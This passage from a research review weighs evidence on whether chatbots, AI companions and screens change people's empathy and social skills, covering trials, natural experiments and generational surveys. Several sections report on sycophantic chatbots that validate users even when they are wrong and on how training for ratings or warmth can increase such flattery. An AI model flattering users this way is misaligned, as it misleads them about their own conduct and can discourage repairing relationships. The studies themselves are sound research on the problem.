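Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, came much closer to measuring a skill. They had 968 US adults comfort an AI that played a person in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or whose parent had just died. Each participant had three typed conversations, each about four minutes long and with a different character.

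Between conversations, a randomly chosen group got personal feedback from an AI coach that had read what they wrote and would answer questions about it. A second group watched two videos by a human communication expert, totaling 92 seconds. A third group got both the feedback and the videos, and a fourth went straight to the next conversation.

GPT-4o scored every conversation on six behaviours. Three were desirable: encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings, and showing that one has understood. The three undesirable behaviours were giving unwanted advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the other person's feelings. If the character says she has been passed over for promotion, "That sounds really disappointing, what happened?" would score well, and "You should start applying elsewhere" would not. The overall score is the total for the desirable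 behaviours minus the total for the undesirable ones.

Compared with practice alone, coaching increased encouragement by 0.59 SD, validation by 0.47 SD and shows of understanding by 0.46 SD. It also reduced all three undesirable behaviours, especially unwanted advice (by 0.57 SD).

| Training between conversations | Overall effect | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% | 1.6% |
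| Two short videos | 0.55 SD | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 SD | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| AI coach and videos | 1.26 SD | 26.3% | 0.4% |

"Reliably" here means that a person's score changed by more than measurement error would easily explain. Kumar and colleagues estimated that error from how much scores varied in the untrained group. A score based on four minutes of chat is noisy, so it had to rise a lot to count as a reliable improvement. Nearly four in five coached participants did not improve that much, even though the group as a whole clearly improved.

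The size of the overall effects depends on which SD is used. An effect of 1 SD here equals 2.9 points on the overall score, but scores in the first conversation had an SD of 4.1 points. Using that larger SD, the coach's effect would be about 0.7 SD, which is still large for a few minutes of training.

The untrained group comforted three troubled characters in a row and barely improved, so conversation with an AI was not enough to teach the skill. Everyday chatbot use resembles this group more than the coached one because it seldom comes with feedback. The videos, a minute and a half of general advice from a human, had more than half the effect of the AI coach, so some of the benefit probably comes from learning what good listening looks like.

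### Whether the scores measure empathy

In this experiment, GPT-4o played the troubled characters, coached the participants and scored them. The coach taught the same six behaviours that earned points, so coached participants might have learned the marking scheme without becoming any more comforting.

To check GPT-4o's scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make the troubled person feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, these raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. At five points they chose it 73% of the time, and at ten points 93%. GPT-4o's scores evidently reflect something ordinary people value, at least when the scores are far apart.

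But the coach's average effect was only 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the coached response about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives about 58%. The raters tested the scoring rather than the training, because they saw conversations drawn from the whole range of scores, not the same person before and after coaching.

Participants in the coach-only group repeated one of the coach's suggested sentences in full in only 1.3% of conversations, though about a quarter of conversations contained a three-word phrase such as "it sounds like". The group's messages also did not become significantly more alike than those of the untrained group. This is some evidence against the fear that learning from AI will make everyone sound like AI, but the experiment was short.

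Participants' opinions of their own empathy barely predicted how they performed. Scores on two questionnaires about empathy as a personal trait explained at most 0.4% of the variation in expressed empathy. Self-ratings made straight after a conversation were hardly better predictors. In 87% of these ratings, participants said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", whereas GPT-4o judged that they had done so effectively only 9% of the time. Harsher scoring by GPT-4o could explain that gap, but not why people who rated themselves higher did no better than those who rated themselves lower.

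Kumar and colleagues conclude that people feel empathy but fail to express it. Some participants may instead have felt little empathy because they knew they were comforting a program. In the trial that compared a chatbot with a classmate, students expressed far less empathy to the chatbot. Someone who types "you'll find another job" to an AI may do much better with a friend who is crying. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues may therefore exaggerate how badly people comfort each other. It still adds to the case against relying on self-rated empathy, because a survey of AI users that did so could miss a large change in how they treat people.

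### From the chatbot to other people

Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone apologised in the weeks after the live chat. A commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), has a one-line abstract: "Sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors." The experiments support the claim about judgments, but their only evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory is stated intentions and letters.

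*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice, including on relationships. It also describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. An AI that says "you did nothing wrong" might therefore affect what happens at home. But people who report following advice may misremember what they did, or credit the chatbot with a decision they had already made. A much better test would be to ask the other person in the quarrel whether they received an apology.

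A different problem for Kumar and colleagues is whether a skill practised in typed messages to an AI would carry over to live conversation with a person. Participants took just over a minute on average to reply, which is longer than people usually have when a colleague starts crying in front of them. Kind words may also not help much if the speaker seems distracted. The researchers limit their findings to people who don't know each other well. A husband who carefully paraphrases his wife's feelings might comfort her, or he might sound rehearsed.

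The researchers also didn't test participants again later, so the gains could have faded by the following week. They could have finished with a spoken conversation in which each participant comforted a person with a real problem, then asked that person how well the participant had understood. Repeating this a month later would show whether the skill lasted.

Some older evidence suggests that practice with machines can carry over to interactions with people. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies of autistic people. In one, people who trained with a conversational program became more skilful in their interactions than people who did not. In another, autistic children talked and interacted more with other people after a session with a social robot than after a different activity. Because researchers designed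 these programs to teach people who find social interaction unusually hard, the studies are poor evidence about how Replika affects an average teenager.

### What children carry over from a voice assistant

Hiniker and colleagues tested carry-over with 22 children aged five to ten. An animated character on a tablet, whose lines a hidden researcher supplied, taught each child that saying "bungo" would make it speak faster. Other conversation partners then slowed their speech, one after another, and nobody reminded the child of the word.

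| Conversation partner | Children who used "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second animated character | 77% |
| A parent in the laboratory | 68% |
| A parent at home | 55% |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 18% |

The children picked up a habit of speech from a machine within minutes, and most of them tried it on a person. With their parents they used it as a joke, often in a robot voice. But when the researcher slowed down, many children just waited politely for the sentence to end (University of Washington, 2021). Hiniker told GeekWire that they had taken the "socially safe route" with a stranger.

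This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear that being rude to Alexa will make people rude to each other. Even five-year-olds can tell roughly who will enjoy being treated like a robot. The evidence is thin, though, because the 18% is only four children, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The researcher also always came after the parent in the laboratory, so the children may have been tiring of the joke, although its reappearance at home suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation.

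A more basic limit is that the children learned "bungo", a new and harmless word, in under an hour. Ordering a device around every day for years might affect them more slowly and less noticeably, and Hiniker accepts that assistants could still influence children in subtle ways. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) describes children calling voice assistants things like "you stupid thing", and parents who worry about their manners. Amazon responded to such worries with a feature that rewards children for asking politely. Whether children who insult a device become ruder to their classmates is a separate question. Teachers could help answer it by rating the children's manners without knowing who has a voice assistant at home.

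### One model, two sets of instructions

The agreeable chatbot in Cheng's live chat and the coach in Kumar's experiment were both versions of GPT-4o. They differed mainly in their instructions. The chatbot approved of whatever the user had done, while the coach told people that they were giving too much advice and should ask more questions. The results can't be combined into a verdict on AI conversation, because Cheng's experiment measured willingness and Kumar's measured performance. But a survey that records only hours spent with "AI" would not distinguish between users of the two versions.

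Instructions can also make a working AI tool agree with users less often. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that prepares people to negotiate with each other. At first it affirmed users in 36.6% of cases, nearly twice the rate of human mediators. Its designers then told it to challenge vague answers and test users' expectations against reality, and they strengthened a second AI that checks its messages. The rate fell to 16.8%, below that of the human mediators. This comparison partly answers Meng's objection, because professional mediators are a more realistic standard for such a tool than strangers on Reddit.

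Warning users seems to work less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but did not detectably make people more willing to repair the conflict (0.06 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.17), though a small benefit is still possible. Because everyone talked to the agreeable version, the study can't show how much harm there was for a label to prevent.

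The harder problem is that people like agreement. In Cheng's live chat, participants rated the approving AI's answers as better and were 13% more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them. Training a chatbot on users' ratings could easily make it more flattering. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a similar risk from training for friendliness, though a warm tone did no extra harm in Cheng's experiments.

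Kumar's participants accepted criticism. More than half of their follow-up messages to the coach asked for help, with questions such as "What can I do better?" But they knew they were in a training exercise, and the quarrel or bereavement was someone else's. A person who opens ChatGPT after a row with a partner wants something different. A list of their communication errors might be good for their skills, but they would probably close the chat.

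## Natural experiments and usage records

The randomised trials of AI conversation lasted five weeks at most, and nobody is likely to assign children to years of it. But companies and governments sometimes change who can use a technology for reasons unrelated to any particular user's social life. Such a change, which researchers call a natural experiment, might be a launch in one city or a new age limit. It can substitute for random assignment because it determines who gets the technology instead of leaving people to choose.

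### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a company launches an AI companion for children in Northtown but not in neighbouring Southtown. Teachers in both towns rate how well a group of ten-year-olds settle disagreements, on a scale from 0 to 100, just before the launch and again two years later. The averages here are invented:

| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown (launch) | 60 | 62 | +2 |
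| Southtown (no launch) | 66 | 71 | +5 |
| Northtown minus Southtown | −6 | −9 | −3 |

Someone who saw only the later scores might blame the companion for a gap of 9 points, although 6 of them were there already. Someone who looked only at Northtown might conclude that the companion had helped, although children of that age improve anyway. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts one town's change from the other's:

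(62 − 60) − (71 − 66) = −3

The estimate is that Northtown's children ended up 3 points below where they would otherwise have been.

This assumes that both towns would have changed by the same amount without the launch, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. If Northtown closed its youth club that year and its children would have gained only 2 points anyway, the companion had no effect. Researchers can check whether the two towns changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, that supports the assumption, but it can't rule out a youth club closing in the same month as the launch. One such coincidence ruins a study of two towns, but most should cancel out across 200 towns with many launch dates.

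The 3-point loss is also an average over every child in Northtown, including those who never downloaded the app. If a fifth of them used it and the others were unaffected, users lost 15 points on average. This dilution usually makes effects harder to detect, since a 1-point loss among users would lower the town's average by only 0.2. But the comparison also captures harm to children whose friends have withdrawn, which an experiment on individuals would miss.

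### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook spread in much this way, opening at Harvard in 2004, then at Columbia, Stanford and Yale, then at other colleges, and finally to the general public in 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges when Facebook arrived with changes over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

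Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived at their colleges, especially depression, and more students said poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports increases of 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety. These are relative increases, so if 10% of students would have been depressed anyway, a 7% increase raises the share to 10.7%. The newspaper also applies the figures to students who had an account, but the study compared colleges, so its estimates should include students who never joined.

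This is better evidence of cause than the surveys that Haidt and Orben argued over, because no student decided when Facebook would reach their college. It is still open to several objections:

- The order of arrival was not random. Lasting differences between Harvard and a small state college don't matter here, but it would matter if mental health was already getting worse faster at the colleges that came first.
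- Students reported their own symptoms. Reading about other people's troubles on Facebook might have made them readier to admit their own.
- The comparison ended once everybody could join, so it can't show what ten years of use does.
- Facebook in 2005 was a website for fellow students, which makes it a doubtful guide to TikTok.

Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. A student who stayed in on Friday could see photographs of a party she had missed. Replika doesn't show users their classmates' lives, so there is little reason to expect the same harm from it. The study's design is still worth copying. If universities gave students an AI companion on different dates, researchers could ask roommates to rate how each student handles a disagreement before and after getting it.

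### Bans on social media and phones

A ban can serve as a natural experiment in removing access, but only if people obey it. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), one of the first evaluations followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Up to 19% had used a fake account on some platform, and up to 29% had used someone else's. Daily use was stable at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16.

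The reported results don't include friendships, time with friends or social skill, and the ban changed so little that effects on them would be very hard to find. If all of the remaining 15% had quit because of the ban, and quitting increased their time with friends by 0.2 SD, the average for all under-16s would rise by only 0.03 SD. A simple comparison would need over 17,000 adolescents in each group to detect that reliably. Over-16s are also an imperfect comparison group, because social media use changes with age anyway and a sixteen-year-old may have fifteen-year-old friends who are subject to the ban.

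In *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, Holt (2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. If the ban had pushed children towards chatbots, it could also have served as a natural experiment on AI.

School phone bans are easier to enforce, and they change lunch for everybody at the school at once. Who sits alone, who gets invited to join in and how quarrels end reflect social skill much more closely than a depression score does. But a school may ban phones after an unusually bad year for bullying. Bullying would then probably have fallen somewhat anyway, making the ban look more effective than it was. A ban during school hours also leaves a child free to spend the evening on Character.AI.

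### Replika users before and after their first forum post

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to study AI companions, but without an outside event. The team, led by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, searched Reddit's main Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of their use, then compared everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before with the year after.

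They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI. To make the groups comparable, they estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, and compared people with similar likelihoods. This left 1,984 Replika users, between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the comparison groups, and slightly fewer in the voice-assistant group.

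Relative to all three groups, Replika users wrote more posts that software classed as lonely, depressed or suicidal. For loneliness, the increase was 0.44 to 0.58, apparently in percentage points, or roughly one extra post in 200. The paper also gives relative differences of 63% to 106% for loneliness, which sound much more alarming.

Most of the loneliness result seems to come from changes in the comparison groups. Replika users' posts apparently stayed about as lonely as before (a change of 0.03 in the paper's table), while the other groups' posts became less lonely (changes of −0.30 to −0.47).

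Matching can produce this pattern even if Replika has no effect. Suppose Replika users write lonely posts 4% of the time in a typical year, and film fans 2%. To find film fans who resemble Replika users, a researcher picks those who were at 4% in a given year. Many of them were having an unusually bad year, so the group's rate falls to 3% the next year. The Replika users stay at 4%, so the analysis appears to show a harmful effect of 1 percentage point.

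The timing of people's first AI use also makes cause hard to establish. Interviewed participants often said they had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. A divorce in March could explain both a first Replika post in April and a lonelier year afterwards, and matching people on the year before doesn't correct for it.

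A first post may not mark the start of use, because some people presumably used Replika for months before writing about it, and some may have joined a forum to complain. The researchers collected posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic chat that February, which caused an uproar in the forums. If someone first posted then, their posts from the "after" period may describe losing the companion they knew.

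The interviews bear more directly on social skill. One of the 18 participants, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, had rehearsed with a chatbot character that resembled her and said it helped him put his thoughts in order. Another no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that companions quietly make human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". The second participant's account fits that well, but 18 volunteers can't show how common it is. The Reddit data are mixed. Replika users' ratio of replies to new posts fell relative to that of people in the chatbot and voice-assistant groups, but there was no detectable change relative to people who had not posted about AI.

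### What posts can and cannot show about skill

Yuan and colleagues also found an increase in "interpersonal focus", which they consider a benefit and measure by counting words that refer to people. If the count includes posts in the Replika forums, a user who writes "she told me she missed me" about a chatbot will raise it. Even if it doesn't, people can write more about relationships without being better at them. The loneliness scores don't measure social skill either, since a lonely person may write very kind replies.

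Those replies could be used to test skill. Many people on Reddit describe a bereavement or a row with a flatmate, and strangers answer them. Coders who don't know when someone started using an AI companion could score that person's answers over several years for the behaviours that Kumar and colleagues measured, such as giving unwanted advice. This would record unprompted expressions of empathy, with almost no burden on the people studied.

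It would still miss a lot, because people answering on Reddit can take an hour to write a sentence and never see the other person's face. They also choose which posts to answer, and a chatbot may have written their replies.

Forum posts are better evidence of whether people have stopped turning to each other. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares forums whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with control forums, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Monthly posts rose by an estimated 5.1%, with an interval that rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies had found falls of 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, and 8.3% in Reddit advice communities, so displacement evidently varies between online communities. Asking strangers how to fix a printer also gives people little practice at friendship, so even a large fall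 in posts would be weak evidence that social skills had declined.

### What ChatGPT's records add

Companies have much better records of AI use than Reddit does. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, using automated analysis to protect users' privacy. They also surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the heavy use or the dependence came first.

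Because this use is concentrated among few people, a study that selects participants from usage records can detect much smaller differences than a random survey of the same size. Suppose one user in 100 regularly confides in ChatGPT. A random survey of 4,000 users would include about 40 such people, and could reliably detect a difference in social skill between them and everyone else only if it was at least 0.45 SD. If OpenAI used its records to invite 2,000 such people and 2,000 others, the same number of questionnaires could detect a difference of about 0.09 SD.

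Usage records also don't depend on people's memories. Two weeks after the trial in which people gave up AI, Zhao and colleagues asked participants how much they were using it. Those who had stopped for two weeks reported less use than those who had stopped for a day (by 0.43 SD). But 326 participants also shared their ChatGPT usage data, which showed no significant difference in time, messages or sessions. These data covered only ChatGPT and were too noisy to rule out a difference. Still, the participants had an obvious reason to report using less AI, because they had just taken part in a study about using less of it.

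A chat log can show that a woman asked ChatGPT whether she had been unfair to her sister and that it told her she hadn't, but not whether she rang her sister the next day. To find that out, researchers would have to link the logs to information from outside the chat, such as the sister's own report.

### When an AI companion changes or disappears

Companies often change or withdraw AI companions with little warning. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. These disruptions, along with national blocks and outages, are the obvious candidates for natural experiments on AI.

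| Event | Who lost what | What they could use instead | Could it reveal a change in social skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Subscribers everywhere lost erotic chat | Replika for other conversation, or a rival app | Hardly, since conversation continued and many users got the feature back |
| Italy's ChatGPT block, spring 2023 | People in Italy lost ChatGPT | Other chatbots, or tools that get round the block | No, because it was brief and ChatGPT was new |
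| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users lost a model that some loved | GPT-5 | Only an effect of the chatbot's style |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Under-18s lost open-ended chat | Other chatbots, or a false age | Possibly, over a year or more |
| Any outage | All users, usually for hours | Another chatbot, a person or patience | No, but it might show whom people turn to |

For 19 of the 30 events, Do and colleagues analysed Reddit posts from 90 days before to 14 days after. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later posts depart from it. They compared the results with forums about films, mental health and Alexa to help account for other things happening at the time. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The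 increase was smaller for stress and slightly larger for suicidal expression, though the uncertainty interval for suicidal expression included zero.

These estimates may be too high for a typical product change, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users had lost the companion altogether or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. An event can also change who posts. Even if measured perfectly, a rise in distress over 14 days would not show whether people had become better or worse at dealing with each other.

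#### Replika's erotic chat

Replika removed erotic role play for everyone in February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied 12,793 posts from that January and February in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts also rose much more than it had over the same weeks of 2022. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika.

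This is good evidence that many users were upset, although De Freitas and colleagues say the design cannot establish cause. It is a poor test of what AI conversation does to people, because users could still talk to Replika at length, and in late March the company let those who had signed up before 1 February restore the old version. That cut-off date allows a clean comparison between people who joined in the last days of January and people who joined a week later, but neither group had used Replika for long enough to lose any social skill.

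#### Italy's block and the loss of GPT-4o

Italy's block on ChatGPT, unlike Replika's change, had a comparison group, because neighbouring countries kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. The chance that an Italian programmer with a listed employer or institution would release software on a given day fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. This was the only significant result among the eight main estimates for those two days, so it may be partly due to chance. Interest in tools to bypass the block also rose, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Claude and Bard (then Google's chatbot) remained available.

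*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the same block, with France or Portugal for comparison, to study how programmers share knowledge and acquire skills. The approach would work for social skills too, but only with a much longer block. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so few Italians can have relied on it for company. Outages are even shorter. They might show whether people ask a colleague when ChatGPT is down, but Zhao and colleagues have already tested that kind of change in a two-week randomised trial.

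When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users still had a chatbot, but its manner was no longer the one they were used to. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found language of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts it examined and 38% of the English ones. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked the mood and topics of a forum for people with AI partners before and after the change. Both papers studied how people felt about the model.

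An earlier update might have been more informative about behaviour, though not about skill. In April 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively flattering and reversed the change within days. If a survey of couples had been running that week, researchers could have checked whether ChatGPT users apologised less than usual, compared with people who used other chatbots.

#### Character.AI's under-18s

Character.AI's age limit is the most promising of these events because it affected children, some of whom used the service heavily. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited them to two hours a day, then imposed the full restriction in late November. They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to K-12 Dive.

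The early evidence is again about distress. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern, who welcomed the restriction, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that children might feel as if their best friend had died. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who had managed their mental health with a companion app and could no longer use it. The loss was clearly painful for some, but a child who grieves for a chatbot can still get better at making friends without it.

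To find out, researchers would need ratings of the same children's social skills from before November 2025. Some schools may have them, since teachers already fill in forms such as the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire. Finding a fair comparison would be harder. A user aged 17 years and 11 months closely resembles one who has just turned 18, but loses access for only a month. A thirteen-year-old could lose access for nearly five years, but no users that age were allowed to stay. Researchers would have to compare them with thirteen-year-olds who had never used Character.AI, and those children may have been more sociable to begin with.

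Many children may not have stopped using the platform. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes its age checks as weak and easy to get around with a false date of birth. Children who did leave could use ChatGPT instead, and both possibilities would dilute any effect.

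## Changes in empathy and social skill across generations

Smartphones and social media have been common for long enough that, if they seriously harmed social skill, people who grew up with them might score worse than earlier generations did at the same age. Most researchers who have compared generations relied on questionnaires, but they at least asked about empathy or social skill, which few of the social media experiments measured.

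### A fall in self-rated empathy

The psychologist Sara Konrath, with Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing, pooled 72 samples of US college students from 1979 to 2009 in *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2010). The 13,737 students had all completed at least one part of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the self-rating scale described earlier. Scores fell on two of the scale's four parts, empathic concern (sympathy for others) and perspective taking, and did not change significantly on the other two.

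Language Log's *Psycho kids today* quotes the trend lines, on a scale from 1 to 5, and works out the falls in standard deviations:

| | 1979 | 2009 | Fall in points | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 4.06 | 3.64 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Perspective taking | 3.66 | 3.36 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

These are large changes for this field, but they were publicized in more dramatic terms. In a press release, *Empathy*, the University of Michigan described students as "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than those of 20 or 30 years before. Stein (2010) reported in *College students may be lacking in empathy, study finds* that the researchers had converted the scores to percentiles, which gave falls of 48% and 34%. A fall of 0.65 SD would put the average student of 2009 at about the 26th percentile of 1979, which is 48% below the 50th. The 40% is presumably a rough average of the two figures.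 It describes a fall in students' percentile rank, and doesn't mean that they had lost 40% of their empathy.

Language Log also points out that the trend is based on 72 sample averages, mostly from convenience samples of students. If researchers at different universities used the scale in later years, differences between their students could look like a generational change. Self-ratings may also partly reflect how people want to appear. Women rate themselves as much more empathic than men do, but reviews cited by Language Log found almost no sex difference in physiological reactions or unobtrusive observations. The fall in scores could therefore mean that students cared less about seeming kind.

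### The recovery

Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, extended the series by nine years and found that both empathic concern and perspective taking had risen since 2009. They also found that perspective taking rose in the American Freshman Survey and empathic concern rose in Monitoring the Future, both nationally representative surveys. Sampling error is therefore much less likely to explain the recovery than the original fall.

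Accounts differ on how much empathy rose. A press release from Konrath's university, carried by NonProfit PRO, describes empathy as almost back to its 1970s highs. Scientific American's *The kids are all right* puts the low point in 2007 and reports that a decade later, empathy was higher than at any time in the previous 39 years. On either account, the rise must have been roughly as large as the fall, and it took about a third as long.

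The press release also says that empathy was higher when loneliness was higher, and suggests that lonely young people may reach out more. With one average per year, this link is weak evidence of cause, because any two things that rose after 2008 will appear connected. But it is another reason not to use loneliness as a proxy for poor social skill, since doing so would have meant expecting empathy to fall during those years.

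### Children who started school in 1998 and 2010

Douglas Downey, a sociologist at Ohio State University, once told his son that the younger generation had terrible social skills, probably because of screens, and his son asked how he knew. To find out, Downey and Gibbs (2020), in *Kids These Days*, compared two groups from a national study of American children. According to *Tech not hurting social skills of 'kids these days'* (2020), 19,150 of the children started kindergarten in 1998 and 13,400 in 2010. Teachers rated them six times by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11, and parents rated them three times by the end of first grade. The ratings covered skills such as making and keeping friends, getting along with people who are different, and controlling one's temper.

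Neither teachers nor parents rated the later group as less skilled, and teachers tended to rate it slightly higher. Within each group, children who spent a lot of time on screens developed much like those who spent little. However, social skills were slightly lower among children who used online games or social networks many times a day, which Downey called "a pretty small effect". This is still the most relevant result for heavy AI use, though children who get on badly with classmates may well spend more time online as a result.

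The comparison between the two groups depends on teachers having kept the same standards. Suppose that children's ability to settle disagreements had fallen by 0.3 SD. A teacher who gives the average child in the class an average mark would give the same marks as before, so the ratings wouldn't show the fall. They could miss a real improvement in the same way. *Socioeconomic, Ethnic, Racial, and Gender Gaps in Children's Social/Behavioral Skills* (Downey, Workman and von Hippel, 2019) reports a good reliability of about 0.86 for the kindergarten ratings of interpersonal skill. But reliability measures how consistently a questionnaire ranks children at one time, and teachers can rank a class consistently while expecting less of everyone. Parents' ratings don't solve the problem, because parents presumably compare their children with others of the same generation.

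Shifting standards matter less for the comparison of heavy and light users, since the same teachers rated both in the same years.

*Kids these days and kids those days* (Frye, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern over an earlier period. Parents, teachers and the pupils themselves generally rated social skills higher in 2007 than in 1988, although the change varied with sex, grade and who did the rating. The questionnaire had changed between those years, so Frye and colleagues converted scores from one version to the other using a few hundred people's answers from the development of the newer version. This corrects for differences between the questionnaires, but it can't show whether a teacher in 1988 would have rated the same child more strictly than a teacher in 2007.

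College students' self-rated empathy was falling during much of that period. Both trends could be real, since the studies measured different abilities at different ages, but citing only one trend could make that generation look better or worse.

### Five days at a camp without screens

Tests with right answers avoid the problem of shifting standards. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) gave two such tests to sixth-graders from one Californian public school. One used 48 photographs of faces, and the other used filmed scenes with the speech removed. Fifty-one of the students spent Monday to Friday at a nature camp that banned phones, computers and television, while the other 54 had an ordinary school week.

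| | Camp, before | Camp, after | School, before | School, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 faces | 14.02 | 9.41 | 12.24 | 9.81 |
| Emotions identified in silent scenes | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved significantly more than the school group on both tests, by 0.33 SD on the faces and 0.66 SD on the scenes. But Jarrett (2014) objects in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?* that the campers had started out worse and merely caught up. This is nearly right for the faces test. The campers improved by 2.18 errors more than the school group, but they had started 1.78 errors behind, so they finished less than half an error ahead. It is not right for the scenes, where they finished 3 percentage points ahead.

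The campers took the first test right after getting off the bus, when they may have been too excited to concentrate. They took the second after a week outdoors, while the other children had just finished a week of lessons. Nobody assigned the children to groups at random, but the school sent its whole sixth grade to the camp, so few can have gone because they were especially sociable.

Even a fair comparison would not have isolated the effect of removing screens. The campers also slept in cabins together, hiked, built emergency shelters, learned archery and spent all day with their classmates. Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the group, the outdoors and the missing screens, but they think face-to-face time mattered most. That is plausible, and if it is true, a camp that allowed an hour of television each evening might have worked just as well. Television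 accounted for about half of the campers' usual four and a half hours of screen time, and texting for less than an hour, so most of what the ban removed was not digital conversation.

The speed of the change is another reason for doubt, because a child who had missed years of practice at reading faces would be unlikely to catch up in five days. The time together may instead have led the children to pay more attention to one another, and so to make better use of a skill they already had. Uhls and colleagues did not test them again later, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted once they were home.

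### Age, period and cohort

The trends over decades have a different weakness. A change in average scores can come from three sources. An age effect comes with growing older, a period effect reaches everyone alive at a particular time, and a cohort effect stays with people who grew up in the same years. The three are hard to separate because

year of survey = year of birth + age

Konrath and colleagues compared students of about the same age, so aging can't explain the trend. But a 20-year-old in 2018 was born nine years after a 20-year-old in 2009. If the later student is more empathic, the reason could be a different childhood or something about life in 2018.

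Surveying older people as well is of only limited help in distinguishing a cohort effect from a period effect. If empathy rises by 0.02 SD with each later year of birth, 50-year-olds in 2018 will score 0.18 SD higher than 50-year-olds in 2009, because they were born nine years later. A period effect that raises everyone's empathy by 0.02 SD a year predicts the same difference. The two explanations imply different age effects, but nobody knows the true age effect from other evidence.

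Sudden turns are easier to interpret than steady trends. If something around 2008 changed how everybody thinks about kindness, scores should have turned at about the same time in every age group. If phones change people by shaping their childhoods, the turn should appear first among children and reach 50-year-olds decades later. The update covered high school seniors and college students averaging 20 years old (Lumer, in *Empathy is on the rise in young people*). These groups are too close in age to distinguish the two explanations.

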